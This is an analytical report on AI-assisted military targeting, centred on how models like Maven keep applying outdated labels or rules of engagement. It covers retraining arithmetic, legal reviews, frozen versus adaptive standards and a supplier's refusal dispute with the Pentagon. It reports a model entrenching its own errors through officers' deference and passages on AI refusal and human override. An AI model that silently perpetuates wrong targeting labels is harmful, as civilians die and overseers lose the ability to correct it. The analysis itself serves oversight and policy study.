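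David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is likely, given how the military describes its procedures, but it doesn't show how carefully the person checked. Klare reports that critics have also blamed overreliance on AI for civilian damage in the Iran war more broadly, but without showing how it affected this target.

Software could also have contributed by speeding up the work. Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to The Decoder. At half an hour each, vetting 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. An army that generates targets faster without adding reviewers has less time to check each one, even if the software makes no mistakes. No public account gives the time anyone spent on the Minab file.

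Targeting staff were scarce before the software arrived. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The two readings are therefore compatible. People created the wrong label and left it in place, and software may have carried it into a strike plan faster than the remaining staff could check it.

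### What automated checks would catch

Two kinds of software could help in a case like Minab. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. Other software could compare old and new satellite images of every listed site, even when no reviewer is suspicious.

The gain could be large even with a mediocre detector. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets has 50 outdated entries, and the software flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the sound ones. It would flag 135 sites, 40 of them outdated and 95 sound. If a proper check takes an hour, 20 analysts could check the flagged sites in about seven hours, compared with 50 hours for the whole list. Ten outdated entries would remain among the 865 unflagged sites. That is about 1 percent, down from 5 percent in the original list, but automation bias could lead officers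 to treat those sites as cleared.

Image comparison also depends on which earlier image the software uses. Comparing a 2019 picture of Minab with one from 2026 might have revealed nothing important, because the building was a school in both. The software would have needed an image from around 2013, when the military label was still true. If each review replaces the reference image with a newer one, the software can miss changes that happened before the newer image was taken.

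Other changes are harder to see:

| What changes | Does image comparison find it? | Does a check against public maps find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A base building becomes a fenced school | Yes, if the earlier image predates the fence | Yes, if the map lists the school |
| Displaced families move into an empty barracks | Only if they leave visible signs | Probably not |
| Soldiers move into a school | Only if they leave visible signs | No, the map still says "school" |
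| A new order protects a type of building that officers could previously attack | No | No |

An enemy could exploit the map check by listing a barracks as a school. Because the listing would only trigger a human review, it would delay the attacker but would not by itself protect the barracks.

The problem in the last row of the table needs a different remedy. Suppose the database lists 200 currency-exchange offices as targets because they move money for an armed group, and headquarters then orders forces to stop attacking such offices. All 200 entries are now outdated, but a text search could find them in seconds if they record what the buildings do and why officers considered them targets. Entries made outdated by a new rule can then be easier to find than entries made outdated by a change at a building. If the entries contain only the words "valid military target", somebody has to reopen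 every file, as with the old labels for money changers.

Detection alone would not have saved the school. An analyst had already noticed the changes, and the planning platform reportedly contained warnings about old data. Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. Unless someone updates the entry by hand, a flag in Maven could have no more effect than the analyst's note did, and another command could keep using the old label.

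A stricter design would block a strike until a named person had resolved the flag. Officers would sometimes lose a target during the delay, especially a mobile missile launcher, which may leave within minutes. That risk does not apply to a building that has stood in the same place for over a decade. The law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and at Minab the United States and Israel had chosen the day the war began. Waiting a few more hours to look at a current photograph would have put them at little disadvantage.

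## Can retraining, testing and legal review keep a model current?

Someone with access to a target database can correct an entry in minutes. To correct a model trained on that entry, developers need a new label, another round of training and a test that uses up-to-date answers. Retraining restored some of Maven's accuracy in Ukraine, but the labels there were easy to produce because "tank" meant the same as before. When a rule changes, officers have to decide again what the right answers are.

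### Retraining after a new casualty limit

In the earlier example, headquarters lowers the limit on expected civilian deaths from 10 to 1, and 35 of every 100 proposed strikes fall between the two limits. Suppose developers retrain the model once they have 900 decisions from before the order and 100 from after it. For strikes with 2 to 10 expected deaths, the training data then contain 315 "approve" labels from the old decisions and 35 "reject" labels from the new ones. The retrained model gives such a strike a 315/350 = 90 percent probability of approval, so it still approves every one. If officers make 100 decisions a month, it will take more than nine months from the order for the new labels to outnumber the old ones.

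| Method | "Approve" share for 2–10 expected deaths | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all decisions | 90% | The model keeps the old limit |
| Count each new decision 20 times | 31% | Mistakes in new decisions also count 20 times |
| Use only the new decisions | 0% | Developers lose 900 cases |
| Relabel the old decisions | 0% | Somebody has to know which labels to change |

If each new decision counts w times, the probability of approval is

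315 / (315 + 35w),

which falls below one half once w exceeds 9. But the extra weight also makes the data less informative about everything the order did not touch. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights = 2,900² ÷ 40,900 ≈ 206.

With a weight of 20, the 1,000 decisions are only as useful as about 206 equally weighted ones for learning, for example, how officers tell a workshop from a weapons store.

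Discarding the old decisions removes the old limit completely, but leaves developers only 100 cases for teaching the model everything else. If one proposal in a hundred concerns a bridge, they keep one bridge case and discard nine.

Relabelling keeps all 1,000 cases and is the best method if the files record expected deaths. A short program can find the 315 approvals above the new limit and change them to "reject", because those strikes now fail regardless of other factors. Loosening the limit is harder. If it rises from 1 to 10, a strike with five expected deaths no longer fails on that ground, but officers may have had other reasons to reject it, or may have stopped reading once they saw the number. Somebody has to reopen each file. At half an hour each, 315 files take about 158 hours, and a new definition of a fighter could mean reopening all 900.

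The people who retrain, test and review a model need to know which legal definition to apply. Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that a central British instruction on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. Companies develop many of the systems and have no duty of their own to make them comply with the law of war.

Retraining is also harder when officers obey the order. If they stop proposing most of the strikes it forbids, and only 5 of the 35 are recorded as rejections, 98 percent of the labels in that range will still be "approve". Each new decision would then need more than 63 times the weight of an old one to change the model's answer. Developers would do better to ask officers to judge old or invented cases under the new order.

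### Training that takes account of time

*ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) compared some of these methods on legal texts. The researchers trained language models to sort British and EU laws by topic, and to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant had invoked or a court had found violated. They tested the models on the most recent documents. In one version, they trained the model on each period in turn instead of shuffling all the documents together. In another, they also kept training it on saved examples from earlier periods to preserve what it had learned from them, a method called experience replay. The scores are macro-F1, the measure used for the Ukrainian court decisions.

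| Task | Older half of data | Newer half | All, shuffled | All, in date order | Date order with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British laws, 18 topics | 72.9 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| British laws, 69 topics | 50.5 | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| EU laws, 21 topics | 59.2 | 64.1 | 67.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| EU laws, 127 topics | 38.4 | 43.7 | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.4 |
| Violations found | 47.7 | 52.3 | 53.3 | 52.4 | 55.9 |
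| Violations alleged | 43.8 | 49.1 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 49.3 |

Models trained on the newer half of the data did better on every task than models trained on the equally large older half. Training on both halves worked better still, so discarding the old data reduced performance. Training in date order improved results on three tasks and worsened them on the other three, and Santosh and colleagues attribute the worse results to the model fitting recent documents too closely. Replay did better than shuffled training on five of the six tasks, but on four of those five the gain was smaller than the reported standard deviation.

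Old data helped here because most of it was still correct; a 1990 law about fisheries, for example, is still about fisheries. In the casualty example, replay would keep training the model on the 315 approvals that the new order has made wrong, which would preserve judgments it should forget. Developers would have to relabel those cases before replaying them.

Santosh and colleagues also tried training methods that favour patterns found in every period, but on most tasks these did worse than ordinary training. They would suit a changed casualty limit even less, because the new limit is meant to change the decision in the same case.

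### When the model shapes its own labels

Retraining on recent decisions assumes that those decisions express the officers' own judgment. If officers see the model's advice first, the new labels partly reflect that advice. In an earlier example, analysts who saw the model's answer first overruled only 6 of its 20 errors. The other 14 would enter the next training set as correct answers. Even if developers discarded all older data, the retrained model would assign the wrong answer a 70 percent probability in such cases, and so would repeat it. If analysts again overruled 30 percent of the errors, the next round of retraining would produce the same model. The outdated standard would be performatively stable, as defined earlier, and each round would seem to confirm it.

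With a threshold of one half, retraining on new decisions corrects an error only if people overrule the model in more than half of the cases where it is wrong. The West Point cadets would have done this easily, but they could check the advice against a picture. An officer approving names from Lavender's list has much less to check them against. There is no public data on how often officers overrule a targeting model when it is wrong, so outsiders cannot tell whether retraining would correct its errors or entrench them.

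The model also influences which cases get labels. Suppose a new order lets officers target lookouts, but the model has never proposed one as a target. Officers who review only its proposals will never approve a strike on a lookout, so the next training set will contain no such approvals.

To avoid this circularity, an army needs people to judge cases without seeing the model's output. It must draw those cases at random from everything the model scored, including people and objects it ranked low. The reviewers must know the current orders, which probably rules out most contractors, and be able to judge a person's status and how much harm is excessive. In practice, this means an officer who has approved strikes, helped by a military lawyer and an intelligence analyst.

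If these three each spend half an hour per case, 100 cases take 150 working hours in total. In wartime, the army also wants them for real strikes. It could borrow officers from another command, but units of the same army can use different definitions, as Israeli officers said of Gaza.

### What Article 36 and Directive 3000.09 require

Lawyers could also catch an outdated standard if something prompts them to look. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, though agreement is growing that customary law includes a more limited duty of this kind.

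Kwik (2025) writes in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that few states carry out legal reviews, and that people often regard them as a single step just before adoption. Lawyers also disagree about whether decision-support software is a means or method of warfare, and so whether it needs a review.

An Article 36 review checks a system against international law, which may not change when the rules of engagement do. A model that was lawful to use when the limit was 10 deaths does not become unlawful under the treaty when the limit drops to 1. Reviewers can, however, attach conditions for commanders to include in their rules of engagement. One condition could name the orders on which the model's labels are based, so that anyone who changed those orders would know which model to check.

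American policy has more detailed triggers in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on September 3, and no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the policy.

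That text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testers to check any change to a system after its initial operational testing. The military must also monitor for changes to the design or the operational environment that call for more tests. Testers have to confirm that the algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Fast reprogramming would help against striped trucks, but when a rule changes, it helps only after somebody has supplied the right answers under the new rule.

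Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A variant of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. Most models described so far would not need this approval, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, for which a human operator selects the targets, and does not apply to systems that are not weapons.

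It is unclear which of these descriptions fits software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If a weapon needs senior approval, the deputy secretary of defense can waive that requirement when the military need is urgent. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the approval process.

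Congress has added some oversight. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, describes an enacted provision on legal reviews and the notification of waivers. A later bill would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Incident reports might reveal an outdated model, but only if someone counts a strike that followed the old rule as an incident.

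### A new order with no new software

None of these rules clearly requires anyone to check a model when headquarters changes an order but the software stays the same. The national practices in this table come from official statements that Kwik cites. The last two columns are based on the wording of each rule, since no government is known to have settled the question.

| Rule or practice | What triggers a new check | Would a new casualty limit? | Would a new definition of who is a target? |
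|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, usual reading | A new weapon, means or method | No | No |
| Australia | Adapting or modifying a weapon | No | No |
| Britain | A change in a system's use or capability | Arguably | Arguably |
| Belgium | New relevant information | Arguably | Arguably |
| US retesting | A change to the system or its operational environment | Probably not | Probably not |
| US senior approval | A substantial difference in algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or countermeasures | Probably not | Possibly, as a new target set |

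Before fielding a weapon, the American directive requires officials to verify that operators can use it in line with current or reasonably expected rules of engagement. Its definition of an "unintended engagement" also includes collateral damage beyond what the rules of engagement allow. A lawyer could therefore argue that an outdated model causes unintended engagements, which the military must try to prevent. But the monitoring duty concerns changes in a system's design, environment, inputs and use. An officer who saw no such change would have no obvious reason to order a test.

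Kwik identifies a related gap in the rules on repeat reviews. Most of these rules apply when a system changes, but an army can also discover that an unchanged system is dangerous. Kwik imagines drones that mistake civilians for targets when a traditional clothing pattern appears at one particular angle. The flaw existed during testing, but the army learned of it only later.

Under Kwik's proposal, called iterative assessment, every legal approval is provisional. The army collects data from deployments without waiting for complaints, compares reports from different units and revises the approval as soon as it finds a problem. In the clothing example, reviewers might ban the drones from regions where people wear such patterns.

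A new rule of engagement differs from both of these situations because the software, the battlefield and the army's knowledge of the software can all stay the same. Kwik's approach could still cover it if reviewers treated the rule as new information. Kwik also suggests that systems log all their inputs and outputs. Staff could then search last month's recommendations for any that breach a new limit.

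Commercial software developers and some certification schemes, such as those for drugs, already use this kind of repeated review, but it is uncommon in armed forces. Kwik acknowledges that the law does not clearly require it and that states with few resources would struggle to do it. A review office would also probably take more than a month to respond. Kwik therefore wants commanders to watch for patterns of error themselves and act on them. That depends on good records of civilian harm, which armies often lack.

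### Expiry dates, limits on use and fresh tests

An army could, for example, put an expiry date on each model's approval without waiting for lawyers to settle these questions. If the approval lasts 90 days and a rule changes on a random day within that period, the model applies the old rule for 45 days on average. A 90-day approval issued on October 1, 2023 would have lasted until December 30, through all the Israeli rule changes of October and November.

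A safer rule would make the approval lapse whenever headquarters changes an order that the model's labels depend on. The army would need a list of those orders for every model. It would also have to switch models off at the start of a war, when commanders most want them, so pressure for waivers would be strong. Renewal can also become a formality, as when staff repeatedly revalidated the entry for the Minab school without correcting it.

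US policy already requires an autonomous weapon to finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask an operator. This prevents a weapon from searching indefinitely, but it does not stop an army from using a model trained two years ago.

A longer-term limit could confine a model to the theatre its data came from. That would have kept Maven's models out of the Philippines until somebody tested them on local images. It would not have helped in Somalia in 2017, when the rules changed within the same theatre.

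Rewriting the test set is the most direct way to detect the effect of a new rule. Staff keep the facts of 100 past cases but change the answers to follow the new order. In the casualty example, this test would reveal the model's 35 errors on the day of the order. Rewriting the answers takes much less work than relabelling all the training data.

A test of 100 cases can reveal a large problem but cannot rule out a small one. A model that gets all 100 right could still have a true error rate of about 3 percent. If the new order affects only 2 percent of proposals, a random sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of including none of them. Testers should therefore add cases where the old and new rules give different answers.

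Santosh and colleagues note that nearly identical cases with different outcomes would help show how a court's interpretation has changed, but are hard to find. An army can create such cases by asking officers to judge the same file under both orders.

A program can rewrite the answers when only a number has changed. People have to rewrite them when a definition is new or the question is what harm is excessive. A standing panel that judges sample cases unaided could supply answers for testing and, from separate cases, labels for retraining. Its members will sometimes disagree, and if two experienced officers agree on only 80 of 100 cases, a model that disagrees with one of them on 20 may be no worse than a colleague. Panel members may also be stricter or more lenient than usual because they know nobody will die as a result of their answers.

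Militaries have run no well-known trials of approvals that expire when an order does, test sets rewritten after a rule change, or standing panels that judge cases unaided. The nearest precedent for expiring approvals is the temporary permission to risk more civilian deaths that American commanders could receive in Iraq and Syria.

### Models that keep learning in use

A model that learns during deployment could adapt without waiting for developers to retrain it. In a simple version, it updates its estimate after every decision:

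new probability = 0.95 × old probability + 0.05 × latest decision,

where the latest decision is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". Suppose the model starts out certain that officers will approve strikes with 2 to 10 expected deaths. After 14 rejections in a row, the probability is 0.95^14 ≈ 0.49, and the model begins to advise against such strikes. Retraining on pooled data needed more than 315 rejections to achieve the same result. Learning in use can also help against an adaptive enemy, much as spam filters keep up with new kinds of spam.

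But if officers made 14 hasty approvals after a shocking attack, a strict model would become permissive just as quickly, without any commander ordering it. Learning in use does not remove the circularity either, because the model gets no corrections from officers who accept its advice.

It also means that the system in use is no longer the one that lawyers and testers examined. Kwik quotes a warning that continued learning could make a legal review "invalid immediately upon the use of the system", but thinks this concern is often overstated because changing individual weights does not fundamentally alter an algorithm's behaviour. That is fair for a single small adjustment, but in the example 14 of them reverse the model's advice.

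The American directive requires appropriate testing of "any further changes" to a system, but does not state how this applies to a model that changes after every decision. If 50 drones learned separately, testers would soon have 50 different models to examine. Updates from suppliers raise a similar problem. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system military forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

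A common proposal is to freeze the model when it enters service. Reviewers then know which model is in use, but the model cannot adapt to new camouflage and will keep applying a rule after that rule has changed.

A compromise is to let a copy of the model learn while the approved version stays in use. Staff test the copy on up-to-date cases and replace the approved version only if the copy passes. Testing delays every update, a serious drawback against an enemy that repaints its trucks every two weeks. Commanders can change a casualty limit without waiting for this process if they keep the limit outside the model.

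## Is a frozen standard ever better than a changing one?

A model that keeps applying an old rule is a problem only if the new rule is better. When Israel raised its limit on expected civilian deaths to 20 in October 2023, a model trained on earlier Gaza wars would have kept applying the stricter standard. Its rejections would have counted as errors under the new orders, although they would have been correct a week earlier, and it is not obvious that the new orders deserve more respect.

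The case for freezing the standard is that armies often loosen their rules after a shock, when the people deciding are frightened, angry or short of time. Frightened people usually believe they are responding to a real need, so they can't easily tell whether fear is distorting their judgment. If judgment is worst when the most lives depend on it, it makes sense to settle the standard beforehand and keep it somewhere the pressure can't change it, such as in a trained model. The model's weights don't change when an attack happens, so it gives the same answer to the same file during a panic as in peacetime. An officer who objected to every strike under the looser rules would need unusual courage, and commanders could reassign that officer the same day.

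### Machines without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known argument of this kind. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects machines to be more ethical than soldiers in battle, though not perfectly ethical. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure about a target. Its designers need not give it emotions that lead to anger or revenge. It also need not force new information to fit prior assumptions, a human failing that may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

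Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so, and losing a team member was associated with more ethical violations. Of those surveyed, 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and just under 10 percent said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission.

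The survey is good evidence that anger and mistreatment of civilians go together, although heavy fighting could cause both. It is weaker support for freezing a targeting standard, because it covered troops on the ground rather than staff officers choosing targets. It also mostly concerned people who break the rules, while the case for freezing concerns commanders who change them. Even a robot that obeyed its orders perfectly would have applied the limit of 20 as soon as it received the order.

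Arkin's own design would allow this. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes an "ethical governor", a program that checks every lethal action against written constraints before the robot can carry it out. In one simulation, a drone finds a group of enemy fighters at a funeral, inside an area where it may attack. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. Some constraints come from the law of war, which seldom changes, and others from the rules of engagement. Each has a setting for whether it is currently active. The design therefore keeps a soldier's anger out of the decision without making an old casualty limit permanent.

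If officers approved strikes in anger, a model trained on labels that record those approvals will approve similar strikes, even though it has no anger of its own.

Emotions can also restrain people. Sharkey (2012) describes a resistance to killing that armies can get around by attacking from a distance, and cites the army historian S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 to 20 percent of riflemen in the Second World War were able or willing to fire. Arkin also cites Marshall as evidence of how hard it is to train soldiers who will fight. That reluctance may protect a civilian near the target, and a machine without emotions would not have it.

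Arkin and colleagues partly address this with a second program, which keeps a score they call guilt. The score rises when a strike does more harm than the robot predicted, and the program switches off the robot's weapons as it rises, starting with the most destructive. In their example, a strike unexpectedly kills two civilians and badly damages a building. Leaving out a term for friendly casualties, of which there were none, the score rises by

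0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

The 2 is the number of civilian deaths, and the two 1s mean that the deaths and the damage each exceeded the prediction by one level. At a score of 100, the robot loses all its weapons. The score cannot fall during a mission, so the restraint can only tighten unless an operator overrides it and accepts responsibility.

Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily, to show that the idea could work. However, the factor of 0.75 falls as the military necessity of the mission rises. If it were 0.25, the same strike would add only about 19. The restraint would therefore be weakest on the missions that commanders consider most important, where they are probably most tempted to loosen the rules.

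### Committing to restraint in advance

People often make commitments because they expect to judge worse later. In *Fire and Forget* (2021), the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh applies this idea to autonomous weapons. MacIntosh argues that it can be right to launch a weapon and not reconsider if you understand the facts and the moral choice best when making the plan, and expect confusion or temptation afterwards. The same reasoning could support a casualty limit that an army adopts in peacetime and refuses to revisit during a crisis.

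But most of MacIntosh's examples commit people to killing, not to restraint. He thinks that if a commander knew at launch that compassion would later tempt her to recall the weapon, compassion alone would not be a good reason to recall it. She would have a good reason, in his view, if she learned that many more people would die than she had predicted. Committing in advance therefore protects whatever standard someone has chosen, strict or loose. A model frozen in the week after an attack would keep applying that week's standard in calmer months.

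MacIntosh also considers an objection from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A person about to kill may find the act more horrible than expected and decide that justice requires mercy, and using a machine would remove that chance to learn. MacIntosh replies that not every killing teaches something new, and that people can learn afterwards by visiting the scene and interviewing witnesses and relatives. This is a reasonable answer for an army that investigates its strikes, but many armies often don't.

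In his view, the mistake with landmines is to lay them without a plan for deactivating them, when people can predict that the war will end. This suggests that anyone who freezes a standard, such as an army trying to get through a crisis, needs to decide beforehand when to reconsider it. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes further and defends letting machines formulate law as well as enforce it. That would undermine the purpose of committing in advance, because the people making the commitment would no longer choose the standard.

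### What else a frozen model keeps

A frozen model ignores orders to tighten the rules just as it ignores orders to loosen them. Suppose a model has learned a limit of five expected civilian deaths, and the army's orders then change three times:

| Stage | Limit in current orders | Limit in frozen model | Stricter of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After a surprise attack | 20 | 5 | 5 |
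| A month later | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| After a review of civilian deaths | 1 | 5 | 1 |

At the last stage, the model on its own would approve strikes that the army has banned. The army can avoid this by carrying out a strike only if both the model and the current orders allow it, which produces the limits in the last column. The objection about tightening therefore holds for a model used alone, but it is easy to meet when the orders contain numbers.

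Applying the stricter limit also does harm, because some loosening is justified. Suppose the enemy begins firing missiles at a city, and destroying one launcher would kill six civilians nearby but save about 50 civilians in the city. A flat limit of five civilian deaths would forbid the strike.

Checking the current orders also does not remove errors from the training period. If the people who labelled the data counted civil defence workers as operatives, as a source alleges about Lavender, the frozen model will keep giving civil defence workers high scores, and a casualty limit would not reveal the mistake.

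Which period the army freezes also matters. An American model trained on decisions in Iraq in 2003 would have kept applying a limit of 30 expected civilian deaths per strike in later years, when the limit was zero for most targets. Judgment may be calmer in peacetime, but armies then make few strike decisions for a model to learn from, so developers who want thousands of real examples will usually have to take them from a war.

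### Who can replace the model?

Commanders who find a frozen model too strict can retrain it, switch it off or buy another. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* lists the military's possible reluctance to let robots refuse orders among the objections to such machines. Recent American policy suggests that this reluctance is real.

On January 9, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*). Under the strategy, officials must add "any lawful use" language to AI service contracts within 180 days. Its section on responsible AI is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Defense One, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, a presidential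 memorandum in June let the government end contracts with technology suppliers whose conduct repeatedly departs from its policy.

The AI company Anthropic tested how much a supplier can insist on when it refused to let the military use its products, including the Claude model built into Maven, for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. In August, a San Francisco judge had struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation. Even that ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another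 provider, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

Anthropic's limits were a company's conditions of use, not a standard that a model had learned from officers. The company defended its limit on autonomous weapons partly by saying that AI is not yet reliable enough for them, which is a claim about accuracy. The dispute therefore does not directly test whether freezing a standard is better, but it shows how a government can treat a supplier whose restrictions it rejects. The court's concern deserves some weight, since a model that refused during a missile attack could lead to deaths. Voters also have no say in which limits a company chooses.

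A frozen standard can restrain commanders only if somebody outside their control must agree to any change. A legislature could, for example, require any increase in the casualty limit to wait 72 hours, except for strikes on missiles about to be fired. Under that rule, the Israeli order of October 7 could not have taken effect until October 10. The high command might still have issued the order, but it would have had three days to reconsider.

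### Would a written limit do the same job?

Neither a waiting period nor a casualty limit requires machine learning. Ordinary software can apply a casualty limit from a written list. People can read the list, argue about it and see when somebody changes it. In a trained model, the limit is spread across a very large set of numbers and mixed with the effects of every mistake in the training labels.

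Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) similarly point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that seat belts protect passengers without understanding ethics. They would rather engineers built safety measures directly than tried to give machines a moral sense. This seems right for a numerical limit. Freezing is attractive mostly because it fixes a rule in advance, and learning adds little to that benefit.

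Getting a machine to follow a written rule can still be difficult. In *LAWS and the Law*, Kevin Schieman (2024) of the US Military Academy identifies three obstacles: rules come in very different kinds, the meaning of their words varies, and applying them can require reasoning about the situation as a whole. He adds that following the law is demanding for human soldiers too. The three obstacles are serious for a word like "excessive" but matter much less for a limit of five deaths. The software then only has to compare its estimate of the deaths with the limit, though that estimate may be wrong.

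A learned model may help in judging strikes that the written limit allows. Suppose the rules allow up to ten expected civilian deaths, and a proposed strike on one low-ranking fighter would kill eight civilians. Officers in earlier wars may have nearly always rejected such strikes, although no rule required it. A model trained on their decisions could learn this unwritten part of the standard, which an army would lose if it froze only its written rules.

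An army could run a frozen model alongside its current process and count the disagreements, without giving the model the power to block strikes. If the frozen model rejected 5 of every 100 approved strikes in September and 40 of every 100 in October, ministers or a parliamentary committee would know that something had changed. They would have a reason to find out whether the officers had become less careful, the targets had changed or the model had stopped working on a new battlefield, since the count alone would not show which. Commanders could still turn the model off, so the count would be most useful if somebody else ran the model.

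### Practical wisdom and past verdicts

Someone might accept all this and still think past verdicts are a poor substitute for the people who gave them. In Aristotle's ethics, good judgment depends on practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and respond well. People develop it through practice and experience, and learning rules is not enough because part of the skill is recognising when a rule does not fit.

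*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) applies this idea to soldiers using AI whose workings nobody can fully understand. One example is the "naked soldier", an enemy whom an attacker catches bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The soldier is a lawful target, but the attacker may hesitate. A targeting system could classify the soldier correctly and still miss whatever made the attacker hesitate.

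Wood and Rebera write about people who use AI, but their argument also bears on models trained on past verdicts. If an officer decides not to attack the bathing soldier, the file may record only "rejected". The next file might show a soldier washing next to a rocket launcher while the crew loads it. An officer with good judgment would see why the second case is different. A model trained on the verdicts might have learned to reject strikes on people near water, or learned nothing from one unusual case among thousands. The verdict records one decision, not the ability that produced it, which the officer can use again when circumstances change.

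Wood and Rebera argue that nobody can codify this ability, since otherwise engineers could, and probably would, have built it into the systems already. This argument is less convincing for learned models than for written rules, because engineers use machine learning largely to find patterns that nobody knows how to write down. Wood and Rebera also say developers cannot train a targeting system on every factor that might matter, but no officer has met every such factor either. The paper does not test whether officers or models do better in cases unlike any they have seen, which is the comparison that matters.

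They treat judgment as a resource that tiredness, stress and overload use up. They would have commanders use opaque systems only when their judgment would otherwise run out, which would also keep officers in practice. A superior should give a distressed subordinate explicit orders about what that person may do. A commander whose intuition is far from the established rules should think again.

These recommendations partly support freezing, because an explicit order replaces judgment with a fixed rule when judgment is likely to be poor. But they depend on a calmer superior, and on October 7 the high command itself changed the Israeli rules. There is also no way to measure how much judgment a commander has left, so she has to estimate it herself, which an angry or exhausted person may do badly.

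### Learning moral verdicts from a crowd

The critique by Talat and colleagues responded to Delphi, a language model trained in 2021 to give moral verdicts on short descriptions of situations. Much of its training data came from Reddit and paid crowd workers. Three workers assessed each example, and the majority answer counted as correct.

Averaging people's answers works well for some questions. When visitors to a contest guessed the weight of an ox, the mean was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues object that an ox has one weight that anyone can check, while a moral question has no such measurement. The majority can be wrong, as they believe it is in parts of Europe where most people hold prejudiced views of Roma.

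A majority vote also hides disagreement. Suppose 60 percent of people think an action is acceptable. The majority of three randomly chosen workers will then call it acceptable with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65.

If the software shows only the more likely answer, it will show "acceptable" every time, and users will never learn that 40 percent of people disagree.

Moral judgments also change, and Talat and colleagues stress that they change through debate and dissent. Many 19th-century Americans accepted slavery. A model trained on their verdicts would have kept reproducing that view after most people had rejected it. Talat and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see and contest the norms that affect them. They add that a model like Delphi obscures who is responsible, because its verdicts combine the opinions of many workers and match no particular person's view.

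Military officers differ from Delphi's crowd workers because they know the law and can be held responsible for their decisions, but pooling their verdicts can still produce a standard that no officer held. The example of slavery is a strong argument against freezing moral standards forever, but a weaker one against keeping a casualty limit fixed during a war. Secret orders issued hours after an attack do not come from public debate either. The frozen model and the new order both fail the standard that Talat and colleagues propose, because the people at risk cannot contest either one. A published limit that a legislature could debate would better meet that standard.

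Talat and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in writing than in virtual reality. This is a problem for any model meant to predict what officers will do in action. It is less of a problem if the goal is to preserve officers' calmer judgments, since the written answers may be the ones worth keeping.

### Do changes in the rules follow reasons or pressure?

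Human judgment does not automatically keep up with events. Officers carry habits from one war into the next. Units of the same army can apply different standards, as some Israeli officers said of Gaza, and soldiers usually follow a new order whether or not it is wise. An argument for adaptable human judgment has to compare models with real officers and soldiers rather than with Aristotle's ideal of a wise person.

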